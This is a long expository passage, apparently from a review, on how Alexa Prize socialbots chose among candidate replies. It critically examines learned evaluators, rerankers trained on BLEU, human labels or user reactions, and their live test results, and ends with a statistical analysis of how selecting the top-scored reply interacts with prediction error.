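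The "incorrect" evaluator did much better than the rest, and Khatri and colleagues don't explain why. Annotators were supposed to mark a reply as incorrect if it was irrelevant or inappropriate, and as on topic if it was relevant. Yet the evaluators predicted "incorrect" with 93% accuracy and "on topic" with only 64%. The labels also don't fit the definitions. Annotators judged 55% of replies not to be on topic or relevant but only 44% to be incorrect, so they apparently judged at least 11% to be neither relevant nor irrelevant.

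Annotators may have reserved "incorrect" for more obvious failures. A simple baseline that used only the averaged word vectors of the remark and the reply reached about 83% accuracy on this question, which suggests that many of these failures were recognisable from their wording. Stock phrases such as apologies for not understanding would be easy to detect.

The 44% share is also surprisingly high. Khatri and colleagues report that the 2017 socialbots had an error rate (the share of replies that annotators marked incorrect) of 13.22% around the end of the semifinals. Perhaps many of the 15,000 conversations came from earlier in the competition, when the socialbots were worse. If so, an evaluator trained on them would have learned from many bad replies of a kind that later socialbots rarely produced.

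### Agreement with an overall score

Amazon also compared the evaluators' predictions with a more general judgement, for which annotators scored 2,000 replies from 1 to 5 on how coherent and engaging they were, given the conversation so far. The same four correlations appear in both papers, but two of them are swapped between questions.

| Evaluator | Yi and colleagues | Khatri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
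| Comprehensible | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| On topic | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Interesting | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Natural to continue | 0.3 | 0.3 |

One of the papers has presumably swapped the two figures. The Matthews coefficients are slight evidence for Yi and colleagues' version, because the "on topic" evaluator predicted its own labels better than the "interesting" one did. But annotators might care more about interest than topic when they score a reply overall, and then even a poor estimate of interest could be more informative. The evidence doesn't show which version is right, so choosing a ranker's weights from either would be unwise.

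In their abstract, Yi and colleagues describe the evaluators as "highly correlated" with human evaluation. This is generous, since even the best of the four correlations leaves 84% of the variation in the scores unexplained, and the weakest leaves 96%. Some of the unexplained variation is unavoidable because annotators disagree with each other, which limits how well any model can predict their scores.

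The 2,000 scores are also human judgements of single replies, so they can't show whether the evaluators' predictions matched what users wanted. Neither paper compares those predictions with user ratings. Khatri and colleagues report that replies annotators labelled as on topic and interesting were associated with the highest user ratings, but they give no figures. Because this finding concerns the human labels and not the predictions, it supports the choice of questions more than the evaluators. The association might also come from differences between socialbots, since a better socialbot would tend to have both more interesting replies and higher ratings.

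Human labels like these distinguished between socialbots to some extent. Gabriel and colleagues report that in the third round's semifinals, annotators judged 65% of the finalists' replies coherent and 62% engaging, compared with 70% and 67% for the best socialbot. The researchers found that socialbots with a larger share of engaging replies tended to have higher average ratings, but acknowledged that predicting the rating of an individual conversation remained difficult.

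### Reranking generated replies

Yi and colleagues then tested whether the evaluators could improve a reply generator. Their generator was a sequence-to-sequence model, a neural network that read the user's current remark and the exchange before it, then wrote a reply one word at a time. They trained it on about 4 million pairs of remarks and replies from 370,000 Alexa Prize conversations that users had rated highly.

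A generator like this learns to give high probability to the replies in its training data. Phrases such as "I don't know" can follow almost anything, so they occur often and the generator tends to overuse them. The team hoped the evaluators would counteract this.

In the first experiment, the generator stayed the same and the evaluators helped to choose among its replies:

1. The generator produced 15 candidate replies by beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial sentences at each step instead of committing to one.
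2. The four evaluators scored each candidate.
3. A reranker, a small neural network, turned each candidate's four evaluator scores into a single number.
4. The system output the candidate with the highest number. Without the reranker, it would have used the one that the generator considered most probable.

Training the reranker to weigh the four scores required examples of better and worse candidates. The team compared candidates using BLEU rather than human annotators. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many of a text's words and short phrases also appear in a reference text, which here was the reply a socialbot had given at that point in the stored conversation.

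For every pair among the 15 candidates, the team labelled the one with the higher BLEU score +1 and the other −1. They then trained the reranker to score the +1 candidate higher than the other by a certain margin as often as possible.

So the reranker learned which combinations of evaluator scores usually went with replies worded like the original, not which replies annotators would like best. If replies that seemed less interesting had tended to match the originals better, the reranker would have learned to prefer them.

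This would be reasonable if the original replies were reliably good, but they came from highly rated conversations, which can still contain bad replies. Alana's team faced the same credit assignment problem. Yi and colleagues print two randomly selected examples, and the original reply is poor in both. In one, the user asks for Fox News, and the socialbot says its developers are working hard to get recent news. In the other, the socialbot offers to talk about movies or music, the user chooses movies, and the socialbot asks "shall we chat about something else" before mentioning its love of music and movies.

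In the second example, the best of the new systems replied "what actor", which is barely a sentence but stays on the topic of movies. The reply shares no words with the original, so its BLEU score is zero. A perfectly phrased question about the user's favourite actor would have scored little higher.

BLEU also penalises replies that are shorter than the reference. The socialbots' replies averaged 23 words, while the generator's replies in the printed examples have between two and thirteen. Against a 23-word reference, the standard penalty multiplies a 5-word reply's score by about 0.03 and a 10-word reply's by about 0.27. The reranker could therefore have learned to favour longer replies. Length was an input to the evaluators but not to the reranker, so the evaluators' scores may have given the reranker some information about it.

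Reranking raised the average BLEU score from 5.9 to 11.6. This shows that the reranker had learned the task it was trained on, and that the evaluators' scores contained enough information for it to do so. ROUGE, which also measures overlap with the original reply, rose too. The number of different two-word phrases in the replies increased by about half, so the reranked replies were more varied.

The team repeated the experiment with a generator trained on 9 million Reddit comments and a new reranker. BLEU roughly doubled again, from 3.9 to 7.9. Yi and colleagues conclude that the evaluators also help select more coherent and engaging replies in conversations between people. However, nobody judged the Reddit replies for coherence or engagement, so the result shows only that the chosen replies were closer in wording to the real comments.

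A reranker that used only each candidate's length and its probability under the generator would have been a useful control. Without one, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the evaluators' estimates of quality.

### Training the generator on the evaluators' scores

In the second experiment, the team changed the generator itself. It first trained the generator in the usual way, then continued training with a loss that included the evaluators' scores. Training reduces the loss, which had two parts:

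loss = cross-entropy − λ × (sum of the four evaluator scores)

Cross-entropy is low when the generator gives high probability to the words of the original reply. The second part lowers the loss when the evaluators score the generated reply highly. The constant λ sets the weight of the evaluators' scores. The team set λ to 10 because that value gave the best BLEU score on a separate set of conversations, so BLEU influenced this experiment too.

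Training the generator requires calculating how a small change in its weights would change the evaluators' scores. But a generator normally outputs definite words, and a small change in its weights usually leaves those words the same. The team therefore gave the evaluators a weighted average of the possible words at each position. If the generator gave "dogs" a probability of 0.6 and "cats" 0.4, the evaluators received 0.6 times the numbers that represent "dogs" plus 0.4 times those for "cats". This average changes smoothly with the probabilities, which makes the calculation possible.

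The evaluators stayed fixed during this training, so their errors were never corrected. The generator could lower its loss by producing text that was more coherent and engaging, or text that the evaluators overrated. The blended words may have made overrating more likely, because the evaluators had learned only from real sentences. The cross-entropy term limited this risk by keeping the generator close to the original replies.

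This method changed the automatic measures far less than reranking did. BLEU rose from 5.9 to 6.2 with the new loss alone, and to 12.2 when the team also reranked the new generator's candidates. Yi and colleagues suspect that reranking did better because it optimised BLEU directly.

### What annotators thought of the replies

Automatic measures are a poor guide to conversation quality, so the team also had four annotators rate 250 interactions, scoring each version's replies from 1 to 5 for coherence and engagement.

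| Version | Coherence | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 2.34 | 1.80 |
| With reranking | 2.42 | 2.16 |
| With the evaluators in the training loss | 2.36 | 1.87 |
| With both | 2.55 | 2.31 |

Reranking raised engagement by 0.36 and coherence by 0.08. Combining it with a change to the training loss raised engagement by 0.51 and coherence by 0.21. Changing the training loss alone made little difference.

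The paper gives no confidence intervals. If single scores had a standard deviation of about 1 and each average came from 250 independent scores, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.09. Both engagement gains would then be much too large to attribute to chance. The coherence gain from both methods together would be a little over two standard errors, and the coherence gain from reranking alone would be less than one. Agreement between annotators was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

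This is better evidence than the BLEU scores, because the annotators judged the replies themselves rather than their resemblance to the originals. It suggests that a ranker built on the evaluators can select replies that people find more engaging, even when it is trained on a target as crude as BLEU. The reason is less clear, since the "interesting" evaluator was weak. The gain may come more from the evaluator for natural continuation, or from a preference for longer replies.

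The starting point was also very low. Even the best version averaged 2.31 for engagement, well below the middle of the scale. It is easier for the evaluators to choose a better reply when the default reply is often something like "so do you" than when a socialbot's modules offer hand-written questions and news stories.

Most importantly, the annotators judged replies inserted into stored conversations, and no Alexa user heard or rated those replies. Annotators' preferences may not predict user ratings. MILABOT's Supervised AMT ranker, for example, chose replies that crowdworkers preferred, but users rated it no higher than a fixed rule.

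### Which teams used the evaluators to choose replies

CoBot left ranking to the teams, and few of them appear to have used the evaluators for it. Khatri and colleagues' statement that many teams adopted Amazon's models refers to the whole set, which also included classifiers for topics, dialogue acts and sensitive content. When they describe how the 2018 teams ranked replies, they don't name any team that used the evaluators. The closest matches are SlugBot and Eve, whose rankers used several features, including whether a reply was "deemed coherent". That judgement could have come from Amazon's evaluators or the teams' own models.

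Amazon supplied the evaluators again throughout the third round, according to the *Foreword Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge*. The clearest example of their use comes from that round, in the DREAM socialbot from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. As Kuratov, Yusupov and colleagues, in *DREAM technical report for the Alexa Prize 2019*, describe, DREAM had more than 25 modules, which the team called skills, and chose among their replies in several steps:

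1. A set of rules decided which skills should propose a reply.
2. The evaluators scored every candidate reply on the five questions. Other models checked it for toxic language and estimated whether it would make the user end the conversation.
3. DREAM discarded candidates that failed the checks for toxic language, banned words or ending the conversation, and marked down those that repeated earlier replies.
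4. It gave each remaining candidate a weighted sum of two numbers, the skill's confidence in its own reply and a score from the evaluators.
5. It spoke the candidate with the highest total, sometimes adding the user's name or a question that led to another topic.

The team doesn't publish the weights or explain how it combined the five evaluator outputs into one score. The weights matter because each skill sets its own confidence, which doesn't always match the quality of its replies. With equal weights, for example, a reply with a confidence of 0.98 and an evaluator score of 0.4 would beat one with 0.7 and 0.6. In March 2020, the team updated a skill that retrieved replies from a collection of human conversations. The new version had very high confidence, and DREAM began to use its poor replies much more often. User ratings fell that week, although a faulty update to another skill was also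 to blame. The evaluator score evidently had too little weight or was too inaccurate to keep DREAM from choosing the poor replies.

The team later checked its method against its own labels for 3,400 candidate replies, taken from about 400 points in conversations. It labelled only about 750 of them appropriate and the rest inappropriate. Because the set includes several candidates for the same remark, it is more relevant to ranking than the isolated replies on which Amazon tested the evaluators.

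| Method | Correlation with the team's labels |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, as used by DREAM | 0.278 ± 0.039 |
| Weighted sum with weights tuned on labelled replies | 0.293 ± 0.038 |
| Gradient boosting, 17 features | 0.326 ± 0.040 |
| Gradient boosting, 26 features | 0.335 ± 0.040 |

The 17 features were the skill's confidence, the five evaluator outputs and 11 outputs from the models that checked for toxic language, banned words and ending the conversation. The other nine came from models that judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The team left these models out of the socialbot because the largest needed too much computing power for such a small gain.

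All four correlations are modest, and the differences between them are not much larger than the variation between random splits of the data. The team calculated the correlations over all the candidates together and doesn't report P@1, so the results don't show how often DREAM put an appropriate reply first. About 22% of the candidates were appropriate, so a random choice would have succeeded roughly that often.

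Kuratov and colleagues found that the evaluators' estimate of whether a reply was interesting contributed strongly to the gradient-boosting model. That evaluator had done worst on Amazon's own test, where it was less accurate than always predicting "no". Both results can be true because the model could use the evaluator's probabilities and combine them with other features. Amazon may also have improved the evaluator before Kuratov and colleagues used it.

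It is unclear whether DREAM ever used its gradient-boosting model in conversations with users. Gabriel and colleagues write that DREAM used a learned selector whose features came from models that compare the meaning of sentences. But the DREAM team reports that it relied on the weighted sum for most of the competition, and describes the learned model as part of an upcoming version.

DREAM also used the evaluators to filter Reddit comments before any conversation began. The team collected about 2 million comments for one of its skills, and filtering them with the evaluators and its toxicity classifier left 80,000. The evaluators therefore influenced which replies were available to DREAM, in addition to which one it selected. The team doesn't report how many comments each model removed or whether the filtering improved the replies.

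The DREAM team also does not report how the evaluators affected user ratings. DREAM's average rating rose from about 3.0 in December 2019 to about 3.4 in late April 2020, but during those months the team also added many skills, fixed bugs and improved the transitions between topics. The team ran A/B tests almost daily towards the end, but it published no result from a test comparing the weighted sum with and without the evaluators, which would have measured their effect.

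The team tried to divide the credit for ratings among DREAM's skills by giving each skill a share of the conversation's rating. A skill's share was larger if DREAM had used it often or near the end of the conversation. This method can't measure the evaluators' contribution, because they scored candidate responses from every skill.

The evaluators seem to have become less prominent after that. *MIPT DREAM*, by Kumeyko, Serikov and colleagues, reports that the DREAM team introduced a new response selector based on tags for the fourth round. Amazon's summary of that round, in the abstract of *Alexa Prize Technical Paper 2021* (2021), lists improved classifiers, a punctuation model and a new reply generator among the tools for teams, but does not mention the evaluators. The list may be incomplete, so Amazon may still have offered them.

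## Rankers trained on judged appropriateness and on the user's next reaction

Several later projects replaced the final user rating with signals about single replies. Some asked people which candidate replies were appropriate, much as Amazon had done for the CoBot evaluators. Others used what the user said next. Both signals avoid the problem of dividing one rating among 20 turns, but they don't measure how the user felt about the whole conversation.

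### Alana's filter for Wikipedia replies

In 2018, Alana's team built a classifier to catch bad replies from its Wikipedia bot, such as those that were too generic or about a different person with the same name. The team took 880 of the bot's replies from conversations with a balanced mix of ratings and labelled each by hand as appropriate, potentially appropriate or inappropriate.

It labelled about 1,000 more replies automatically. A reply counted as appropriate if the bot had asked whether the user wanted to hear more and the user said yes. It counted as inappropriate if the user ended the conversation straight after it and gave a rating of 2 or lower.

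The classifier was a small neural network that took as input the reply, the user's remark, the last sentence of Alana's previous turn and the name of the bot that produced that turn. Cercas Curry and colleagues report that it classified 88.18% of the development set correctly. That set held about a tenth of the labelled replies, roughly 190, so the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. They don't report how common each label was, so it is unclear how much better this is than always guessing the most common label.

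The automatic labels may also have made the task too easy. Every reply that the team automatically labelled appropriate included an offer to say more, so a classifier could get those right by detecting the offer. The labels also contained errors. A "yes" may show interest in the subject rather than approval of the reply, and a user who leaves and rates the conversation 1 may have been annoyed ten turns earlier.

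Alana used the classifier in live conversations, but only for the Wikipedia bot, which was eighth of nine on the priority list. The team published no comparison of user ratings with and without the classifier.

### Why random bad replies make poor training data

Researchers have often trained rankers with randomly drawn replies as the bad examples. Alana's team did this with its first learned ranker, which performed poorly with users. Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues measured how much better a ranker becomes when people label the bad replies in *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue* (2022).

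The Amazon researchers ran their own socialbot with Alexa users. It had a few template-based modules for subjects such as films and music, plus a neural generator, and four variants of that generator produced extra candidate replies. Annotators saw all the candidates for a turn, between five and six on average, and marked as good every one that was relevant and did not contradict anything the socialbot had said earlier. The training set had 17,778 good replies and 78,273 bad ones from 1,501 conversations, and the test set came from another 142 conversations.

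The team then trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on six versions of the training data and tested each resulting ranker on the annotators' labels. The scores below are P@1, called Recall@1 in the paper, which is the share of cases in which the ranker puts a good reply first.

| Good replies per turn | Bad replies | P@1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | Labelled by annotators | 0.659 |
| One | Labelled by annotators | 0.628 |
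| One | Similar in meaning to the good reply | 0.533 |
| One | The good reply with some words replaced | 0.532 |
| One | Random, half from the same conversation | 0.506 |
| One | Random, from other conversations | 0.488 |

Judging by the published counts, a random choice would succeed about 39% of the time. The ranker did only about 10 percentage points better than that when its bad examples were random replies from other conversations, and about 24 points better when they were replies labelled as bad. The good examples were the same in both cases.

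Performance peaked at five random replies per turn and then fell, perhaps because a larger sample contains more acceptable replies.

In one of the paper's examples, a user says they like rock and their favourite band is the Arctic Monkeys. The ranker trained on random bad replies picks a reply that repeats this back and then asks who the user's favourite artist is. The ranker trained on labelled replies picks one that asks for a favourite rock song. A ranker can reject most random replies by topic alone, so training on them does little to teach it to reject an on-topic reply that asks a question the user has just answered.

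Hedayatnia and colleagues report in their abstract that rankers trained with labelled bad replies scored 13 points higher than those trained with artificial ones. That gain, from 0.532 to 0.659, includes the benefit of having several good replies per turn. With one good reply per turn in both cases, the gain is just under 10 points. The remaining 3 points may be due to chance, since they are less than the 5-point standard deviation the paper gives for repeated samples of the one-reply data.

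The choice of model mattered much less than the training data. DialogRPT, an existing ranker trained on Reddit comments, scored 0.481 before further training on the labelled replies and 0.647 after it.

About 52% of the training turns had no good candidate reply, compared with 18% of the test turns. The paper doesn't explain this gap, which is far too large for a random split of the conversations. All the rankers were tested on the same turns, so the comparisons between them should hold, but the scores may not carry over to other conversations.

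Hedayatnia and colleagues did not test any of these rankers on users. A rule-based ranker chose the replies in their live socialbot. Using their labels as a proxy for reply quality would also introduce a new error, because a dull reply counts as good if it is relevant and consistent. Training on these labels therefore does not reward a ranker for choosing an interesting reply over a dull one.

### Athena's ranker

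Harrison, Rajasekaran and Walker (2023), in *A Transformer-based Response Evaluator for Open-Domain Spoken Conversation*, tested such a ranker on users. Athena often had several on-topic replies to choose from. For music, one module followed a script, another built questions from a database of artists and albums, and a third supplied trivia. Athena's rule-based ranker gave priority to the module that had produced the previous reply, then to any other module on the same topic. It had no good way to choose between on-topic replies from modules with equal priority.

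In one example, a user asks for music and then says they have no favourite musician. A question about why the user likes music and one about Fleetwood Mac get the highest labels. Facts about the world's largest piano and about Britney Spears get low labels, although they are also about music.

The team sampled 2,094 turns with their candidate replies. Of these, 1,600 were split evenly across 16 topics and, where possible, across the ratings users gave the conversations. The team included many turns in which the user had asked a question, because Athena answered questions poorly. The researchers and their lab-mates then marked the replies they would say next. They found no good candidate for 19% of the 1,600 turns. Only one person labelled each turn, so the labels may partly reflect that person's taste.

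The resulting ranker, Athena-RR, was another version of BERT. The team trained it first on a public collection of conversations with random bad replies, and then on their own labels. Its input included four turns of conversation, the current and previous topics, and the name of the module that produced the candidate reply. Some trivia items appeared repeatedly and were almost never chosen, so the team limited how often each one could be used as a bad example.

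The team held out 89 turns for a test on stored conversations. Besides the rule-based ranker and DialogRPT, it tried DynaEval and FED. DynaEval scores the coherence of the whole conversation, and FED uses a language model to estimate how likely the user is to respond with remarks such as "That's really interesting!" or "That's pretty boring."

| Ranker | P@1 |
|---|---|
| Athena-RR | 0.708 |
| Rule-based ranker | 0.562 |
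| DialogRPT, best version | 0.472 |
| FED, best version | 0.416 |
| DynaEval | 0.213 |

With an average of 3.4 candidates per turn, a random choice would pick a good reply at least 29% of the time, so DynaEval did worse than chance. Athena-RR picked a good reply on 63 turns and the rule-based ranker on 50. The difference is about 15 percentage points, with a standard error of roughly 7, so the test by itself is only moderately strong evidence that Athena-RR was better.

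### Athena's live test

The live test was much larger. Harrison and colleagues ran the two rankers at the same time and compared 6,358 conversations.

| | Rule-based ranker | Athena-RR |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3,502 | 2,856 |
| Average user rating | 3.64 | 3.77 |
| Average number of turns | 15.0 | 24.8 |
| Median number of turns | 10 | 19 |

If users rated all of these conversations, and single ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4, the 95% interval for the rating gain of 0.13 runs from about 0.06 to 0.20. The gain is worthwhile and close in size to the 0.11 drop in Alana's average rating when the Eliza bot was removed.

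However, the team's selection of conversations may have exaggerated the gain. The Athena-RR group includes only conversations in which Athena-RR chose at least one reply. It could do so only from the fourth system turn onward, and only when there was more than one candidate reply and the user had not asked to change the subject. Longer conversations gave it more chances to choose a reply, so some short conversations with users assigned to Athena-RR were probably left out of its group. The team applied the minimum length to both groups, but the rule-based group had no matching exclusion.

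A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the team assigned equal numbers of users to each ranker. The Athena-RR group would then be missing 646 conversations. Removing 646 four-turn conversations from the rule-based group would raise its average length from 15.0 to about 17.5 turns, still far below 24.8. It would raise the average rating from 3.64 to 3.77 only if the removed conversations had averaged about 3.07. Short conversations do tend to get lower ratings, so selection could explain part of the rating gain, but probably not all of it. (If the team assigned more users to Athena-RR than to the rules, more conversations would be missing and the effect could be larger.)

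A cleaner analysis would compare everyone assigned to Athena-RR with everyone assigned to the rules, whether or not Athena-RR ever chose a reply.

Alana's team had made a less reliable comparison in 2018. Conversations that included a reply from its new Reddit bot had an average rating of 3.52, against 3.21 for other conversations on the same day. But longer conversations had more chances to include such a reply, and the team hadn't assigned users to versions with and without the bot.

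Even with this flaw, Athena's test is better evidence for a learned ranker than Alana's or MILABOT's. Training on 2,094 turns labelled by a few researchers helped Athena, while training on nearly 200,000 crowdworker scores did not help MILABOT. These results don't conflict, because MILABOT's live test was too small to rule out a gain of 0.13.

The live test also doesn't show why conversations became so much longer. The labels in the published examples favour questions over trivia, and questions give the user something to answer. If Athena-RR learned that preference, it might have extended conversations without making them much more enjoyable. That would fit the large increase in length and the small increase in ratings.

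Athena-RR's main proxy error is that it copies the judgement of people who worked on the system. They saw only four turns of context, so they might have approved a question that Athena had asked before those turns. They also had opinions about which modules were good, and the module's name was one of the ranker's inputs, so a weak reply from a favoured module could get too high a score.

### Learning from complaints

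Labelling is slow, and the competition produced far more conversation than anyone could label. Gabriel and colleagues report over 240,000 hours in the third round alone. But users respond to nearly every one of the socialbot's replies, often by commenting on it.

Fang's rating predictor needed users' reactions as input, which made it awkward to use as a ranker. A ranker can avoid this problem by using reactions only as training labels. It learns from stored conversations which replies tend to get bad reactions, then predicts the reaction to each candidate reply.

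In *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, See and Manning (2021) applied this idea to a neural generator in Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford's socialbot. They found that many of the generator's errors followed unclear remarks from users. The generator ignored such remarks, made things up, said something unclear or repeated itself. It also made frequent reasoning errors when users were clear.

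Users expressed more dissatisfaction after these errors. Some kinds of dissatisfaction, such as offensive remarks and objections about privacy, also depended on the user's attitudes and on earlier complaints that the socialbot hadn't dealt with.

Users can react differently to the same reply, which limits how well any model can predict dissatisfaction from the reply alone. One user may happily answer a question about where they live, while another tells the socialbot to mind its own business. A complaint may also be about an earlier reply, in which case the wrong reply is labelled as bad. Apologies are especially at risk of being mislabelled, as they were in Alana's training on conversation ratings.

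See and Manning then trained a model to predict whether the user's next turn would express dissatisfaction, and used it to rank the generator's candidate replies. Human evaluators found that it selected better replies. This suggests that complaints contain useful information for choosing replies, but the evidence comes from evaluators' judgements of replies rather than user ratings.

This kind of ranker can also misjudge dissatisfied users who don't complain, either because they are too polite or because they leave instead. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) tests how much a user's next message reveals by comparing it with the user's own report of dissatisfaction. The researchers could detect dissatisfaction to some extent, and found that a change from the user's earlier behaviour or style may be a useful clue. For example, a user who normally talks at length and suddenly answers "okay" may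 be bored. The conversations were typed, so the results may not apply directly to Alexa users.

Choosing the reply least likely to provoke a complaint could also make a socialbot too cautious, because a bland remark like "films can be fun" will rarely annoy anyone, while a strong opinion about a film will delight some users but annoy others.

### The sentiment of the next turn

*What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022) used the sentiment of the user's next turn after every socialbot reply, whereas a complaint detector uses few user turns. A sentiment model scored each user turn from −3 to 3 using both the user's words and the sound of their voice. The researchers then trained BERT to predict the next turn's score from only the conversation so far and the socialbot's reply.

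In another version, the team added 1 to the target if the user continued the conversation and 0 if the user stopped. They trained both versions on 6,215 conversations without labels for individual replies. For comparison, they trained a third model on annotators' judgements of the replies in 500 conversations.

The table gives the Pearson correlation between each model's scores and human judgements of single replies in three test sets.

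| Training signal | Alexa users | Paid testers | Typed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' labels | 0.29 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Next-turn sentiment | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment and stopping | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The model trained on annotators' labels did best on conversations with Alexa users, where the training and test data were most alike. The model trained on sentiment and stopping did better on the other two sets, while the one trained on sentiment alone beat the annotator-trained model only on typed conversations. Five existing evaluation models had correlations between −0.11 and 0.11 on all three sets, so the labels taken from users' reactions were clearly useful, but the best correlation in the table still leaves 88% of the variation in human judgements unexplained.

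The team also compared scores for single turns with ratings of whole conversations. For each conversation, it averaged the annotators' judgements of the replies and, separately, the sentiment of the user's turns.

| Average over the conversation | Correlation with outsiders' ratings | Correlation with users' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' judgements of replies | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Sentiment of the user's turns | 0.48 | 0.38 |

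The best argument for training on reactions is that the user's words and voice predict their rating of the conversation better than a transcript reader's judgment of whether a reply made sense.

However, the 0.38 correlation is between user ratings and the sentiment that the team measured after the user had spoken. A ranker has to predict that sentiment before the user replies, and Ghazarian and colleagues don't report how well their predictions correlated with ratings. That correlation was probably lower, since the predictions are imperfect.

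Sentiment also depends on what the conversation is about. If a socialbot asks about a user's dog and the user says it died last week, the answer sounds sad even if the user is glad to talk about it. A ranker trained on sentiment might learn to avoid such questions.

The team also found that its text-based sentiment scores treated a plain "no" as negative, even when the user was just answering a question. A ranker trained on those scores could learn to avoid yes-or-no questions. Amazon's researchers reduced the problem by using audio, which the university teams never received.

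The stop signal is also crude. Conversations in this dataset ended when the user asked to stop, so the last reply in each one lost a point whatever the user's reason for stopping. With about 10 turns per conversation, that affects roughly one reply in ten, including some that drove the user away and some that had nothing to do with the user leaving.

*User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* also tests a less direct method, in which one model generates the user's likely next utterance, another generates likely feedback, and a classifier scores the sentiment of the generated text. FED, which Athena's team tested, also relies on hypothetical reactions. On Athena's data, FED's scores for interest and engagement were significantly lower for the replies that people preferred. Harrison and colleagues suggest that Athena's conversations differ too much from the Reddit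 threads used to train FED's language model. Real reactions from a socialbot's own users at least avoid that mismatch.

Ghazarian and colleagues tested their models only on stored conversations. Their live socialbot used a rule-based ranker, so the work doesn't show whether choosing replies by predicted sentiment would raise user ratings.

### Predicting satisfaction during the conversation

A socialbot can also use predicted satisfaction to detect that a conversation is going badly. *Offline and Online Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems* (2019) presents ConvSAT, a model that Choi, Ahmadvand and Agichtein built for this purpose using 5,044 rated conversations with Emory University's 2018 socialbot. They wanted the socialbot to detect trouble early enough to apologise or change the subject.

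The team first had to decide which ratings to count as satisfied. Fewer than 1% of raters had left comments, so the team took 20 comments from each rating level and asked one annotator whether the user sounded satisfied. All 40 users who gave a 1 or 2 sounded dissatisfied to the annotator, as did 16 of the 20 who gave a 3, eight of the 20 who gave a 4 and three of the 20 who gave a 5. The team set the cutoff at 3.5.

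The sample is small, and users who leave comments may be unusual, but it suggests that some dissatisfied users still give good ratings. A predictor trained on such ratings would treat those users as satisfied.

The team used hand-written rules to label individual turns for training. Staying on a topic for at least four turns or agreeing four times in a row counted as satisfied, and refusing four times in a row counted as dissatisfied. The team filled in most of the remaining turns from the average so far, and gave the last turn the label that matched the user's actual rating.

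On the test conversations, these rules agreed moderately with human annotators (kappa 0.46), but less than the two annotators agreed with each other (0.75). The rules also rely on a flawed proxy, because a polite user may agree with four dull suggestions in a row.

ConvSAT combined the words of recent turns with features such as sentiment, topic changes, speech recognition confidence and how long the user took to speak. It also took individual letters as input, which can help with misheard names, as when the speech recogniser turned "Aston Martin" into "Ask Tony Martin". Removing the letters made almost no difference, but removing the behavioural features as well reduced accuracy on single turns from 79.3% to 77.3%.

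The 79.3% figure measures agreement with annotators on 1,866 turns. The hand-written rules alone reached 73.5%, and always choosing the more common label would have reached about 57%. ConvSAT correctly predicted whether users had rated the whole conversation above 3.5 73.1% of the time, compared with 59% for always choosing the more common answer. It beat the best earlier method by 2.2 percentage points, a lead of two conversations in a test set of only 93.

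The figures for whole conversations correspond to a correlation of about 0.49 between ConvSAT's yes-or-no predictions and whether the rating was above or below 3.5. With so few conversations, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.6. This is compatible with the correlations of 0.32 to 0.37 that much larger studies found for individual ratings, although those studies predicted the score itself.

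Choi and colleagues didn't test ConvSAT as a ranker or in live conversations, so its effect on user ratings is unknown. It would probably work better as a warning system than as a ranker. In a separate analysis of the behavioural features, the most informative was the longest time the user had taken to speak. That time can't help a socialbot choose between candidate replies, because it is the same for all of them, or doesn't exist if the user hasn't yet spoken. It can still suggest that the user is confused and that the socialbot should try something else.

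### Reply selection in the later socialbots

Learned rankers did not replace rules in the later socialbots. For the 2021 round, the DREAM team moved to a tag-based selector, and Amazon's researchers used rules in the socialbot that supplied the data for both of their 2022 papers.

Some teams instead tried to improve the replies before ranking. Stanford's 2021 Chirpy Cardinal gave its developers more control over the text its neural generators produced, for example by having a generator fill gaps in a partly written reply. *Athena 2.0*, the report on that year's Athena, describes how the socialbot kept track of the people and things it had mentioned, which helped it work out what users meant by a name or pronoun. Better candidate replies can help even a weak ranker, and would have been especially useful to Athena on the turns where the team found no good reply to choose.

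## How choosing the top-scored reply acts on prediction errors

Whatever signal a team trained its predictor on, the ranker used the predictions in the same way, by picking the candidate reply with the highest one. A short argument suggests that this should make a socialbot worse:

1. A reply's predicted value is its real value to the user plus a proxy error.
2. The errors differ between candidate replies to the same remark.
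3. The ranker picks the highest prediction, so it picks overrated replies more often than a random choice would.
4. The reply it picks is therefore worth less, on average, than the predictor promised.
5. So users get worse replies than they would without the ranker.

The ranker favours overrated replies only when its prediction errors differ between candidates, as most errors do. An error shared by all candidates leaves their order unchanged, as *Poolwise* (2026) shows for language models.

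The top-scored reply can fall short of its predicted rating and still be better than a randomly chosen one. Some predictors already account for their own errors, so the shortfall isn't inevitable.

### The simplest model

Suppose that real value and predicted score are jointly normal with correlation r across the candidate replies to one remark. A candidate whose predicted score is one standard deviation above average then has a real value averaging r standard deviations above the mean.

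If the ranker picks the best of n independent candidates, the winning score is above average by the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. This is 1.16 for five draws and 1.74 for fifteen. So, in standard deviations of real value,

gain from ranking = r × expected maximum of n standard normal draws

The table compares this with picking a candidate at random.

| Candidates | Gain if r = 1 | Gain if r = 0.35 | Gain if r = 0.1 |
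|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 1.74 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.88 | 0.25 |

A predictor with a correlation of 0.35 gets 35% of the gain that a perfect one would. The rest is wasted, but replies never get worse on average, however weak the prediction, as long as r isn't negative. (It can be negative. Alana's dual encoder, when trained on conversation length, preferred random replies to praised ones.)

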